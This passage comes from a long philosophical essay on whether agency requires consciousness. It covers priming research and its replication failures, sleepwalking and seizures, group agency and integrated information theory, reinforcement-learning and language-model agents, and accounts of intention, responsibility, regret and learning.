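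Experiments on healthy people can also mistake conscious influences for unconscious ones. Researchers often flash words too briefly for most people to read, then test everyone's ability to identify them and keep only the participants who seem unaware. Suppose 100 people can all see the words just well enough to choose the right one of two 60% of the time. If the test has 20 trials, about 24 people will get 10 or fewer right by chance. The researchers would classify these 24 as unaware, but they saw as much as everyone else and would average 60% on a second test. If the words then influenced their behaviour, the influence would not be unconscious.

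This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average next time. *Regressive research* argues that this tendency could explain many apparent findings of unconscious processing. The paper recommends measuring awareness twice, for example by using odd trials to select participants and even trials to check that they were unaware. In *Progressing, not regressing*, Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023) confirmed that tests of awareness are often unreliable. But they also found weaknesses in the existing remedies, including low statistical power, and proposed a new test.

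### Wanting something without knowing it

TN and DF both knew what they were trying to do. Other psychologists have tried to give people goals without their knowledge, a method called goal priming. *The Unconscious Will* (Custers and Aarts, 2010) reviews the evidence for it. According to *Goal pursuit outside our conscious awareness* (Bownds, 2010), psychologists already accepted that people can pursue a goal without attending to it once they have set it. Custers and Aarts argued that the goal itself can also arise unconsciously.

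In a typical experiment, people come across words connected with a goal and then do an apparently unrelated task. John Bargh and colleagues gave people a word-search puzzle that contained words such as "win" and "achieve". These participants found more words in later puzzles than people whose first puzzle had contained neutral words. In an experiment by Aarts, Custers and Hans Marien, words about exertion flashed on a screen too briefly to read, and the participants then squeezed a handgrip. The words made them start squeezing sooner. They also squeezed harder if visible positive words such as "good" had accompanied the hidden ones. Custers and Aarts concluded that the brain prepares an action when something brings the action's outcome to mind, and puts effort into it when the outcome is associated with something good.

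The handgrip experiment is relevant because it changes the value of an outcome. But the participants knew that they were squeezing a handgrip, because the experimenters had asked them to. They just didn't know why they were squeezing so hard. Similarly, a shopper may know that she wants bread without realising that the smell of a bakery made her want it. So even a successful priming experiment may show only that people are unaware of where a goal came from.

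Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found that priming affects behavior on average. In 2016 Weingarten, Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of words about actions and goals at about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, the average person who had seen the words would outdo about 63% of those who hadn't. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found a similar effect, 0.37 standard deviations, in a larger set of studies. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* reports that an earlier analysis of priming in the workplace also found a moderate effect.

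Attempts to repeat the experiments have been much less successful. *Many Labs 5* discusses a study by Dolores Albarracín and colleagues in which words about action or inaction changed how much 98 people responded in a later task, unless they had already satisfied the goal. Another team repeated the study with 105 people in 2015 and didn't find the predicted pattern. In 2018, researchers at 23 laboratories used 4,493 participants to repeat a well-known experiment in which thinking about professors had seemed to improve trivia scores. The average difference was close to zero.

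In September 2025, Wagge, Balci and colleagues reported the most recent large attempt to replicate a 2010 experiment, which had suggested that making people think about status leads them to behave in a more environmentally friendly way. They found no evidence of this effect in a study involving 3,774 people and 24 student groups in six countries.

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* collected 70 close replications of priming experiments, including many that weren't about goals. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved one of the original researchers succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero.

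The meta-analyses and the replications disagree partly because a meta-analysis can only include results that researchers have made available, and its average will be too high if they publish their successes but leave out their failures. Paul Lodder and colleagues found clear signs of this bias in 246 experiments on reminders of money, which had an average effect of 0.31. Weingarten and Dai and their colleagues found little of it, but the available checks don't always detect it. A large replication that researchers committed in advance to publishing is more trustworthy than an average of small studies, so priming currently provides weak evidence for unconscious goals. Some forms of priming may still work, since the failed replications covered only some of the original designs.

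Even if the meta-analyses are right, it isn't clear that priming produces goal-directed action. Such action depends on both the value of a result and what an act will bring about. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects for goals that people valued more, but no evidence that the effects depended on how easy the goal was to achieve. Dai and colleagues found that lowering the value of a behaviour weakened the effect only when the prime was about behaviour. The other primes may have worked by simple association, much as hearing a yawn can make someone yawn.

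### Acts that people don't remember

Sleepwalkers sometimes seem entirely unaware of what they are doing. They may talk, get out of bed or handle objects, and in extreme cases they have driven cars. According to *Awake or Sleeping?*, the physician Galen reported that he once walked all night in his sleep and woke only when he stumbled over a stone. Sleepwalking begins in deep sleep, and the review describes it as blurring the usual distinction between sleep and waking.

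When researchers first recorded the brain activity of sleepwalkers in the 1960s, they thought that deep sleep was largely dreamless, so they mostly dismissed reports of experiences during an episode. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, a study from 2024, instead asked people about their experiences immediately after episodes of sleepwalking and similar behaviour:

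| What people reported | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| An experience whose content they remembered | 56% |
| An experience whose content they had forgotten | 25% |
| No experience | 19% |

Even the last group may have had experiences and forgotten them completely. So sleepwalking is poor evidence for action without experience, though sleepwalkers are often unaware of their real surroundings. Someone who runs out of the bedroom because she dreams that the ceiling is falling has a goal and feels afraid, even though the ceiling is not falling.

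Epileptic seizures can also lead to behaviour that people don't remember, which neurologists call automatisms. These are often simple movements, such as smacking the lips or fumbling with clothes, but the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described more complex cases. One patient would go on playing the piano during a seizure. Another sometimes had seizures on his way home from work but continued to find his way through busy streets, and later noticed a gap in his memory. A third went on driving, and might discover afterwards that he had gone through red lights.

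These patients had chosen what to do before the seizure began, and what they did was familiar. The red lights suggest that the driver was no longer responding to the possible consequences of his driving, as one would expect if habit had taken over. As with sleepwalking, a gap in memory doesn't prove that the patient experienced nothing at the time. A patient who doesn't answer questions during a seizure has probably lost access to a great deal, but he may still feel something.

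### Which kinds of agency survive without awareness

People keep their temperature and blood sugar within limits without being aware of it, so keeping a set point doesn't require awareness. For outcome-sensitive action, there is evidence only that parts of an act can happen without awareness. If the usual interpretation of DF and TN is right, people can use visual information they can't report to carry out an act, but both patients knew what the act was for. To show that a whole outcome-sensitive act can happen without awareness, researchers would have to change the value of an outcome and find that people adjusted their behaviour while unaware that they were pursuing that outcome. The rats that learned to dislike sugar water adjusted their behaviour, but they couldn't say what they were aware of. None of the patients in these studies has been tested this way.

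There is even less evidence that people plan unconsciously. DF could no longer match her grip to the width of a block after a delay of two seconds, so the information guiding her hand did not last long enough for her to plan a longer activity. A sleepwalker who drives a car may be following a plan, but he may also be having an experience that guides what he does.

TN's walk was intentional under the description "walking down the corridor", which he would have accepted, but not under "stepping around a tripod", because he didn't know the tripod was there. So his case doesn't show that someone can act intentionally while unaware of what they are doing. Nor has anyone shown that people can reject one of their own desires without being aware of it. Showing this would be hard, because an agent needs at least some access to a desire to evaluate it.

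These people were all conscious beings, like the driver who doesn't notice every press of the brake pedal, so their behaviour can't show whether something that has never been conscious could pursue a goal.

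## What do groups and machines that pursue goals show?

Companies and computer programs may be better test cases, because they seem to pursue goals and many people doubt that any of them has ever felt anything. An airline raises its fares to make more money, and a chess program gives up a pawn to win a rook three moves later. One could say three things about such a system:

- It is an agent without being conscious, so agency doesn't need consciousness.
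- It is an agent, but it is also conscious.
- It isn't really an agent.

Everyone has to choose one of these three answers, and each is open to the charge of assuming its conclusion. Someone who thinks that agency needs consciousness has to say that the airline is conscious or that it isn't an agent. She assumes what she wants to prove if her only reason for denying that it is an agent is that it feels nothing, or if her only reason for thinking that it feels something is that it acts.

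Using a group such as an airline to test whether agency requires consciousness risks assuming the answer. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, quotes the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, who points out that a notion of agency that requires consciousness rules out groups from the start. But a notion that mentions only beliefs, desires and behaviour may let them in from the start. Anyone who cites an airline as an agent without consciousness also needs some reason to think that it feels nothing. To avoid assuming the answer, both sides would need separate tests for agency and consciousness, neither of which mentions the other property.

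### A verdict that most of the judges reject

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts a system as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can pursue those goals in line with what it represents. Economists explain prices by treating firms as agents that try to maximise profits. List argues that if we can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, we have a provisional reason to think they are agents. We have no such reason to treat the shoppers in a supermarket as a single agent. An airline also seems to pass the test for outcome-sensitive action, because it drops a route that stops making money even though its pilots can still fly there just as well.

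The best answer to the objection that "the airline wants profits" is just shorthand for what its managers or shareholders want comes from a problem about voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) take an example from legal theory in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

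| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the law, so the court has to settle on a judgement that most of its members don't share. If it accepts the majority's answers about the contract and the breach, it has to find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think she isn't. If it finds her not liable, it has to deny that there was a contract or that she broke it, although two of the three judges accept each claim.

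Sometimes a court can reach a verdict that none of its judges shares. Suppose the law also required that the breach caused a loss, and each of the three judges doubted a different one of the three conditions. Every condition would have a two-to-one majority, so the court could find the defendant liable and order her to pay, although no judge thought she was liable.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a procedure has to work for every combination of consistent opinions, give all members equal weight, and settle each proposition by the same rule, using only the members' opinions about that proposition. No such procedure always gives complete and consistent answers when the propositions depend on each other in this way. To stay consistent, a group therefore can't always copy its members' opinions proposition by proposition. In *Groups with Minds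 of their Own*, Pettit concludes that some groups are subjects in their own right.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen objects that members often have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Suppose judge 2 cares mainly about the verdict. She thinks there was a valid contract, but if she votes that there wasn't, the court will reject the contract by two to one and find the defendant not liable. The court will then be acting on a claim that two of its judges think is false. Moen argues that treating such a group as an agent doesn't help us explain or predict what it does. But people also act on beliefs formed for bad reasons, and they are still agents. Moen's objection is strongest where we can predict the group better from its members' private aims than from its stated judgements.

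*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes a way to test whether the US Supreme Court has a mind of its own. Sometimes most of the justices support one rationale, while the premises that the Court states have only minority support. If later cases gave both the same force as precedents, that would suggest that the Court does have a mind of its own. If they gave more force to the rationale that most justices supported, we could explain the Court's judgements by its members' minds. Neither result would show whether the Court feels anything.

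### Does a company feel anything?

List thinks groups can have awareness, by which he means roughly access consciousness. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a fact in an investigation if it holds the information explicitly and can use and report it. A university can in a sense be asleep during the holidays, when its offices close and its email accounts send automatic replies, though a scandal in the newspapers will wake it up.

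He doubts that groups have experiences, and he bases this on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed. According to this theory, how conscious a system is depends on how much its parts depend on each other. One measure of this, Φ (phi), comes from dividing the system in two and asking how much the future of each half depends on the other. Here are two systems, each made of two switches:

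1. In one system, each switch reverses itself at every step. Anyone who knows a switch's present state can predict its next state without looking at the other switch, so Φ is 0.
2. In the other system, each switch copies the other. Knowing only a switch's own state now leaves one bit of uncertainty about its next state. That makes two bits for the pair. Dividing by the size of the smaller half, which is one switch, gives a Φ of 2.

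A larger system can be divided in many ways, and its Φ is calculated from the division whose parts depend on each other least. List argues that a company's Φ is low because its departments run largely independently, because its board would still partly function if a random process replaced some of the directors, and because most of the thinking happens inside individual heads. He expects a company's Φ to be much lower than a mouse brain's.

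But a low Φ is not zero, so this argument allows that a company may be very slightly conscious. It therefore doesn't refute the claim that every agent has some conscious state. To refute that claim, List would need the theory's exclusion postulate, which says that when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. The employees' brains presumably have a higher Φ than the company, so the company would not be conscious.

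The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects this postulate. He argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because it is at least as integrated and responsive to its surroundings as a small mammal. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies to List that groups could in principle have the kind of integration that consciousness might require, though their consciousness would probably be very different from their members'.

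Even if a company feels nothing, the people in it do, and their conscious choices may end its regresses. For example, a board meeting might end because the directors are hungry. But someone who argues this no longer claims that the agent itself must be conscious, only that it needs conscious parts. A computer program is a better test of that claim, because nobody has found a conscious part in one.

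### How a reward leads to an action

Reinforcement learning is a way to train a program by giving it a number, called a reward, after each thing it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one version, Q-learning. Suppose a robot in the kitchen can pick up a crumb from the floor, which earns 1, or fetch a stool, which earns nothing but lets it reach an apple on a high shelf. Taking the apple earns 10. The robot stores a value for each action, starting at 0. After each action, it works out an error:

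reward + 0.9 × value of the best next action − stored value of the action it just took

It then adds half of this error to the stored value. The 0.9 makes later rewards count for slightly less.

1. At first the robot fetches the stool by chance. The error is 0, so the stool's value stays at 0. Then it takes the apple. The error is 10, so the value of taking the apple rises to 5.
2. The next time it fetches the stool, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the value of fetching the stool rises to 2.25.
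3. The crumb can never be worth more than 1. If the robot now chooses the action with the highest value, it fetches the stool, although this earns nothing by itself.

With practice, the value of taking the apple approaches 10 and the value of fetching the stool approaches 9. Butlin argues that reinforcement learners are agents because they learn to do things for the sake of the results. By contrast, a program that learns to label photographs from correct examples isn't an agent, because its labels don't affect which photograph comes next.

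The robot fetches the stool because this leads to the apple, and it takes the apple because doing so earned a reward of 10. It doesn't need a reason to value the reward, because the arithmetic works without one. *The Motivational Regress* accepts that a machine's series of answers to "why pursue this?" can end with an objective it was given.

The robot doesn't even have to detect the reward when it acts. Butlin points out in his slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, that in simple forms of training the reward arrives after a neural network has produced its output, and only changes how the network will respond in future. If engineers stop the training, the robot will keep fetching the stool without further rewards. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because its past learning explains what it does.

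But this robot would fail the test that psychologists give to rats. Suppose the apples have gone bad, so that taking one now gives a reward of −10, and the robot learns this away from the shelf, as the rats tasted the sugar water again in a separate cage. The robot lowers the value of taking an apple, but the value of fetching the stool is still about 9. So it fetches the stool again, like a rat that has pressed a lever so often that it no longer takes account of what the lever delivers.

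A program that plans can pass the test. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which learns one table of what each action leads to and another of how rewarding each situation is. Like the planner with 81 sequences, it then looks a fixed number of steps ahead and starts on the best sequence. This limit is its stopping rule, so it never has to decide how long to deliberate. If such a planner keeps its tables up to date, one bad apple changes an entry in the table of rewards. Fetching the stool can now earn it at most 0, so it picks up the crumb. Like the rats, the planner has revalued an outcome after contact with it and changed its behaviour before trying the old action again.

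It is harder to say whether the planner feels anything. In his slides, Butlin suggests that a state can be an experience of something as good or bad only if it evaluates that thing, motivates a suitable response, and feeds into further thinking. The values a Q-learner gives its actions don't seem to qualify, because they come at the end of the process and don't feed into further thinking. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a better candidate, because it evaluates possible future positions and uses the results to choose a move. The planner in the kitchen is similar, so the program that passes the rats' test is also more likely to have something like felt value. But Butlin adds that the state must also be conscious, and his other conditions don't show whether it is.

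### Agents that work for a day

Language models begin as networks that learn to predict the next word. Butlin argued in 2022 that such a network isn't an agent, because during training its predictions have no effect on what it reads next. It therefore can't learn to produce one word now in order to get something later. Developers have since trained many language models further with reinforcement learning and connected them to tools, so that the model's commands change what it reads next. As of late 2026, these agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

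An agent fixing a faulty program might read the code, guess the cause, edit a file and run tests, then try something else if the tests fail. If the program might run forever, the agent can stop it after a set time. The agent's own work can end when it judges the task done or reaches a limit on steps or cost. Unlike the agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, this agent doesn't need a proof that its next step will succeed.

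Butlin argues that being good at such tasks doesn't settle whether a system is an agent. Suppose engineers record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation, then train a second network to copy it. The second network behaves the same way, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it didn't learn to do anything for the sake of the results. On his view, a language model is an agent to the extent that learning from results explains what it does.

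List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, looks instead at how we can best explain the system now. He thinks that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts on something like beliefs and goals.
- It has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and goals control what it does. If they had been different, it would have acted differently.

List thinks a computer may still have a choice even if its circuits determine what it will do next. A description of its beliefs and goals leaves out most details of the circuits, so it may be compatible with several actions. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it.

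List denies free will to thermostats and simple chess programs because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choices. This makes agency seem to depend on how clever the person explaining it is. If an engineer found a simple mechanical explanation of a language-model agent, the system would apparently stop being an agent even though its behaviour hadn't changed. List can reply that a good explanation in terms of goals is evidence of agency, not what makes something an agent. The engineer would then have shown that the evidence for the system's agency was weaker than it seemed.

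List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, since a philosophical zombie could meet all three conditions. But his conclusion rests partly on definitions chosen to assume as little as possible, and he accepts that free will would require consciousness if someone showed that intentional agency did. Semler argues more fully that moral agency is possible without consciousness, defending separately the claims that action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding are all possible without experience.

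### Goals of one's own

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Jaeger (2023) denies that any of these programs is an agent. He grants that a program can have a purpose and select tasks without supervision, but he thinks its goals always come from someone outside it, such as a programmer. Organisms set their own goals, and the most basic one is to stay alive.

Jaeger traces this difference to the way organisms produce themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold or join together into working parts such as membranes. They can do this only because the fluid inside the cell has the right composition, which the membranes maintain by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process depends on the others, and together they continually produce the parts the cell needs to survive. A computer, by contrast, doesn't make its own chips by running a program.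 Jaeger accepts that a program could simulate a self-producing system, but not that the simulation would be alive.

Jaeger's condition for agency concerns life, not consciousness. He says that this kind of agency requires neither cognition nor intention, and he counts a bacterium that swims towards food as an agent. If he is right, language-model agents aren't counterexamples to the claim that agency needs consciousness, but bacteria are, unless they are conscious. He also argues that programs can't be conscious because they aren't agents and so have no real cognition. So on his view consciousness depends on agency, which is the reverse of the regress arguments' conclusion.

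It isn't obvious that goal-directed action requires a goal of one's own in Jaeger's sense. The planner stops fetching the stool when the apples go bad, whoever chose its rewards. The woman in the kitchen didn't choose her hunger either, since she inherited it. Jaeger could reply that her hunger helps keep her alive, whereas the robot's rewards serve its programmer. But some of the goals animals pursue don't keep them alive. Many salmon die after swimming upstream to breed. Jaeger says that most such exceptions make sense because they benefit the animal's offspring or relatives, but then the goal no longer comes only from the animal's need to maintain itself. Butlin makes a similar point about feelings. Animals have good and bad experiences connected with reproduction, and he thinks a nonliving system could copy the internal processes behind them.

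Jaeger also thought programs couldn't deal with ambiguous or badly defined problems. This part of his case now looks weak, because a day's work on software usually includes some of them. But he thinks agency depends on how a system is organised, not how well it performs, so even a program that outperformed people at everything wouldn't be an agent in his sense.

### When nobody knows whether a system is conscious

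Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in a company or a program. Even if a planner is clearly an agent, it can't refute the claim that every agent is conscious unless we know it isn't conscious. To use it as a counterexample, we need an account of which systems are conscious. List discusses several such accounts, which he calls bridge principles because they connect what a system does with what it feels.

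Consider a typical company and a network that has learned to play a video game by reinforcement learning. Signals in the network travel only one way, from the picture on the screen to the choice of a move, and its training is over. If each principle told us exactly which systems are conscious, the verdicts would be roughly these:

| What makes a system conscious | The company | The network |
|---|---|---|
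| Being an agent | Conscious, if it is an agent | Conscious, if it is an agent |
| Having a living brain | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Broadcasting information widely within itself | Conscious, if it is organised in this way | Not conscious |
| Integrating information | Slightly conscious, or not at all if the exclusion postulate is true | Not conscious, if its circuits also run only one way |

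If we assume that being an agent is enough to make a system conscious, we rule out unconscious agents from the start. Requiring a living brain assumes the opposite answer, and it would also exclude intelligent aliens with a different biology. The principles about broadcast and integration don't mention agency, so they can provide an independent test. If either is correct and the network is an agent, as Butlin's account implies, then some agents aren't conscious.

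The network would probably fail the rats' test, though, for the same reason as the robot that learned by Q-learning. A planner that updates its tables does better, and if it has no shared workspace, it isn't conscious according to the broadcast principle. According to integrated information theory, whether the planner is conscious depends on the physical computer running it, so it might be conscious on one machine and not on another.

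Machines are less useful for testing the regress arguments. Szangolies gives no way to tell whether a chip contains the right self-copying process, and on Goff's view no machine could lack conscious parts. So at present no machine could refute either argument, but neither Szangolies nor Goff can point to a machine that fails to act because it lacks consciousness.

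## Is there a kind of agency that does need consciousness?

A program that stops fetching a stool when the apples go bad may be an agent without feeling anything, but nobody would hold it responsible for what it does. Perhaps consciousness is needed only for more demanding kinds of agency, such as acting intentionally, answering for what one has done, or learning new ways to act. Several philosophers and scientists defend claims of this kind, and most of them don't rely on an infinite regress. But they use "consciousness" to mean different things, and many of their arguments are better at showing that agency requires access or self-representation than that it requires felt experience.

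### Knowing what one is doing

When the woman in the kitchen reaches for the apple, she can say what she is doing without looking at her arm. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that part of acting intentionally is knowing what you are doing, and why, without observing yourself. If someone asks the woman why she is standing on her son's drawing and she says "I didn't know I was", she wasn't standing on it intentionally.

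Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list, but if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he did. An agent's knowledge of her action is like the shopper's list, because it helps bring about what it describes.

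The claim that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing is meant to hold by definition. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on a pad because he wants to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth sheet is legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was making them.

One reply is that people can be doing something they may not finish. A woman can know that she is crossing the road even though a lorry might force her back. Similarly, the man might know that he is making ten copies if he is going to check the last sheet and write over any faint letters. But suppose he has only one try and has to hand over the pad unchecked. He still knows that he is writing, and that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies. So Anscombe's defenders can retreat to a weaker claim, that anyone who is intentionally doing something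 knows at least one thing she is doing for that purpose.

The weaker claim is plausible for people, but the knowledge it requires is a form of access. The man can have this knowledge without there being anything it is like to have it, as in Semler's example of believing that Switzerland is a country. A program that works through a stored plan can also report its current step without observing its own behaviour. Someone who denies that the program knows anything would need a reason other than its lack of feeling. Anscombe also thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, though it can't tell anyone about it, so being able to report an intention isn't necessary for having one.

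### Controlling a movement

Much of what guides the woman's arm is unconscious. Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, accepts that unconscious processes do much to control people's movements, but thinks that many writers exaggerate what follows from this when they present "zombie challenges", arguments that conscious control matters little to human agency. The woman's fingers may open to the right width without her noticing, but this doesn't explain why she is reaching for the ripe apple and not the bruised one next to it.

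In people, experience and control may be very closely connected. Shepherd (2014), in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, argues that conscious visual experience helps to control action in some circumstances. He also argues that the brain processes behind the experience of trying to do something are not distinct from those behind the trying itself. If he is right, removing the experience from a human brain would also change the trying. But this claim is about brains like ours, and it doesn't rule out an agent in which some other process does the trying.

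Shepherd's account of control starts from the standard causal theory of action, on which an agent controls a movement if the right psychological states cause it in the right way. The "right way" is hard to define. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought that he could let go horrifies him so much that his hands shake and he drops the rope. His desire causes the movement, but he does not control it. *From causation to conscious control* (2023) argues that Shepherd's account fails to distinguish control from mere causation in cases like this.

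Making the desire conscious wouldn't help, since the climber may already be well aware of it. A better answer is that a controlled movement adjusts to circumstances. If the climber had been trying to let go and the rope had caught on his glove, he would have shaken it free. This condition concerns what the agent would do if things were different, not what the agent feels.

The philosopher Wayne Wu starts from what he calls the Many-Many Problem, which every agent with options has to solve. Suppose the woman can see an apple, a pear and a kettle, and could grasp, push, lift or point at each of them. That gives her twelve possible pairings of an object with a movement, and she can act only if one of them is selected. Wu argues that an agent who solves this problem thereby attends to something, because attention is the selection of something to guide a response. If he is right, attention is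 necessary for every bodily action, including easy ones.

If the woman had to choose what to attend to before she could act, that choice would need an earlier act of attention, and so on without end. Wu avoids this regress by treating the selection as part of the action. Her intention to eat something biases the competition towards the apple, and she doesn't have to do anything else first.

But attention may not be conscious. Robert Kentridge and colleagues found that a cue could speed up the responses of the blindsight patient GY to targets that he said he didn't see. Phillips could reply that GY had faint experiences of the targets. Even if that is right, nothing in the Many-Many Problem requires an experience. The kitchen planner also has to pair one object with one movement, and it does so by comparing scores. Wu's argument therefore supports the claim that action needs selection, but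 it doesn't settle whether selection has to be felt.

### Answering for an act

In 1987 a Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house, apparently while asleep, and killed his mother-in-law. A jury acquitted him. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy uses such cases to argue that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of the facts that make it right or wrong. A woman who eats an apple without knowing that it was for her son's lunch isn't to blame for taking his lunch, although she ate the apple intentionally.

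Cases of forgetting are the hardest for Levy. Suppose the boy told his mother about the apple at breakfast and she forgot. He may well blame her, and she may agree, even though she wasn't aware that she was taking his lunch. A defender of Levy's view could trace the blame back to an earlier moment, for instance when she decided not to write a note. If there was no such moment, the defender has to say she did nothing blameworthy. Some philosophers reject this because they think forgetting can itself reveal how little someone cares.

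Levy uses "awareness" to mean access. He thinks that people can check an act against their values only if the relevant facts are available to many parts of the mind at once, as in global workspace theory. The essay *Experience and Autonomy* describes conscious control in a similar way, as acting on reasons and beliefs that one could state if asked. Parks, for example, may have been having a vivid and frightening experience as he attacked, as the studies of sleepwalkers suggest. But he would still be excused, because he had no access to the fact that the person in front of him was his mother-in-law.

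If it is wrong to blame people for what they couldn't have taken into account, then Levy's claim applies to every kind of agent, and none could be responsible without access. But the claim doesn't show that agency requires access, because an agent that isn't responsible can still act, as Parks did when he drove a car.

### Regret

Frith and Metzinger (2016), in *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, look for something that people could not do without felt experience. They set aside many of the usual candidates. In one study they cite, people walking on a treadmill had to change pace when its responsiveness changed. They correctly changed pace for about six seconds before reporting that they had noticed anything.

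Frith and Metzinger also accept that the experience of deciding seems to come too late to cause the act. Their main evidence comes from experiments that Benjamin Libet published in the 1980s. He asked people to move a finger whenever they liked and to note the position of a fast clock hand when they felt the urge. A slow build-up of electrical brain activity, called the readiness potential, began roughly half a second before the movement, but people reported feeling the urge only about a fifth of a second before they moved.

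But an experience that comes too late for one act can still affect the next, and Frith and Metzinger think regret does this. A person who regrets something feels that she did it, that she could have done otherwise and that she should have. Regret hurts, and she can't distance herself from it, because the pain is part of how she experiences herself. Regret often concerns harm to other people, so it makes the group's interests matter to her as her own. She then avoids acts she expects to regret.

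They support this with experiments on cooperation. When people pool money in a group, some contribute nothing and still take their share. Other players will punish these free riders, which keeps the rest cooperating, but they don't punish anyone they think was only following the experimenter's instructions. So beliefs about who acted deliberately help groups to keep cooperating. Not every society bases punishment on intent, though. The Mopan Maya of Central America punish offenders according to the damage they did, and offenders rarely plead that they didn't mean it.

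Frith and Metzinger explain why regret has to be conscious with what they call the argument from transparency. An experience is transparent if the person takes it for reality and doesn't notice that it is a representation.

1. To regret an act, an agent has to distinguish what really happened from what only could have happened.
2. Unconscious processes in the brain produce only estimates of how probable things are.
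3. Conscious experience presents some of these things as simply real and happening now.
4. So only a conscious agent can compare the real with the merely possible, and feel the loss as a fact about itself.

The third step may be true of people, but an agent can mark something as real in other ways. Some poker programs learn by counterfactual regret minimisation. After a hand, the program calculates how much more it would have won with each alternative, then chooses the better alternatives more often. The same calculation can include other people's interests. If eating the last apple is worth 5 to a household robot and −7 to the family, eating it scores −2 and leaving it scores 0. A robot that eats the apple therefore has a "regret" of 2, and is more likely to leave the apple next time. The robot stores what happened separately from what could have happened, so it doesn't confuse the two.

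Frith and Metzinger could fairly reply that the word "regret" doesn't apply here, because nothing hurts and the robot doesn't identify with the loss. But they were looking for something an unconscious creature couldn't *do*, and the robot seems able to learn from its mistakes and take account of a group. They also say that a zombie would lack regret's enormous motivational force. In people, the pain may well supply that force, which we need because we evolved with selfish urges that compete with the group's interests. A robot without such urges would need less force, and its designer could make it give more weight to the family's interests without making anything painful. So their proposal is much more convincing as an account of how human societies came to work than as a limit on every possible agent.

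### Learning while acting

Bryson (2012), in *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection*, also proposes that consciousness serves more than the present act. Conscious attention, in this view, exists mainly to help an agent learn from what it is doing. But it takes time, and a rival may take the food first, so agents should use it where they are likely to learn something useful.

The idea came from an experiment in which Peter Rapp and colleagues trained younger and older macaques to choose between two items at a time from a hidden order (A before B, B before C and so on). The younger monkeys took longer when the two items were close together in the order than when they were far apart. The older monkeys were quick with every pair and made just as many correct choices. But when the experimenters changed which choices earned a reward, only the younger monkeys learned the new rule.

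Bryson suggests that the younger monkeys were using the delay to look for something better. An old monkey has usually learned what works, so it hesitates less and gives up some ability to learn. In another experiment, rats could learn a touch-screen task only if an obstacle in front of the screen slowed them down.

In this theory, consciousness is useful for learning, but Bryson explicitly denies that it is necessary for choosing actions. The old monkeys chose correctly without the delay. An agent needs this kind of attention only if it has to learn and can't learn about everything at once. Bryson says such an agent should concentrate on what it is currently doing and spend longer on what it fails to predict.

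A program could follow both rules by recording its prediction errors, and Bryson would call it functionally aware of part of its surroundings. That doesn't settle whether the program would feel anything, or whether the younger monkeys felt anything that the older ones didn't. Bryson says nobody has yet shown in the laboratory that the search coincides with a feeling of awareness. An old monkey may be just as aware of the items but not bother to look for another rule. Until someone tests this, the theory is evidence that learners need time and selective attention, but what it says about experience is only a guess.

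### Three orders of self

An agent that learns from its actions also has to distinguish them from other events. In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) imagine that Bob has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains. If Bob wants rain and doesn't understand the difference between seeing her wear the coat and making her wear it, he might force her to put it on. To learn what he can cause, he has to keep track of which events he caused. Bennett and colleagues call this record a first-order self.

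They describe two further kinds of self. A second-order self is an agent's prediction of how someone else sees it, which a raven seems to make when it pretends to hide food in one place and then moves it. A third-order self adds another round of such predictions, which lets an agent treat what it does now as evidence of what it will do later, and deliberately limit its future options.

Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, proves that certain tasks require each of these selves, and tests related predictions in simulations:

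| Self | What the proof establishes | What the simulation measured |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | An agent that does better by treating its own acts differently from other events must represent the difference. | How well two learning rules cope with new tasks. The rules disagreed on 31% of tasks, and the one that kept more options open did better. |
| Second-order | A speaker who doesn't know how a listener reads signals can succeed reliably only by using the listener's response to a test. | How often messages got through: 19% with no test signals, 93% after two well-chosen ones, and 96% when the speaker knew the code. |
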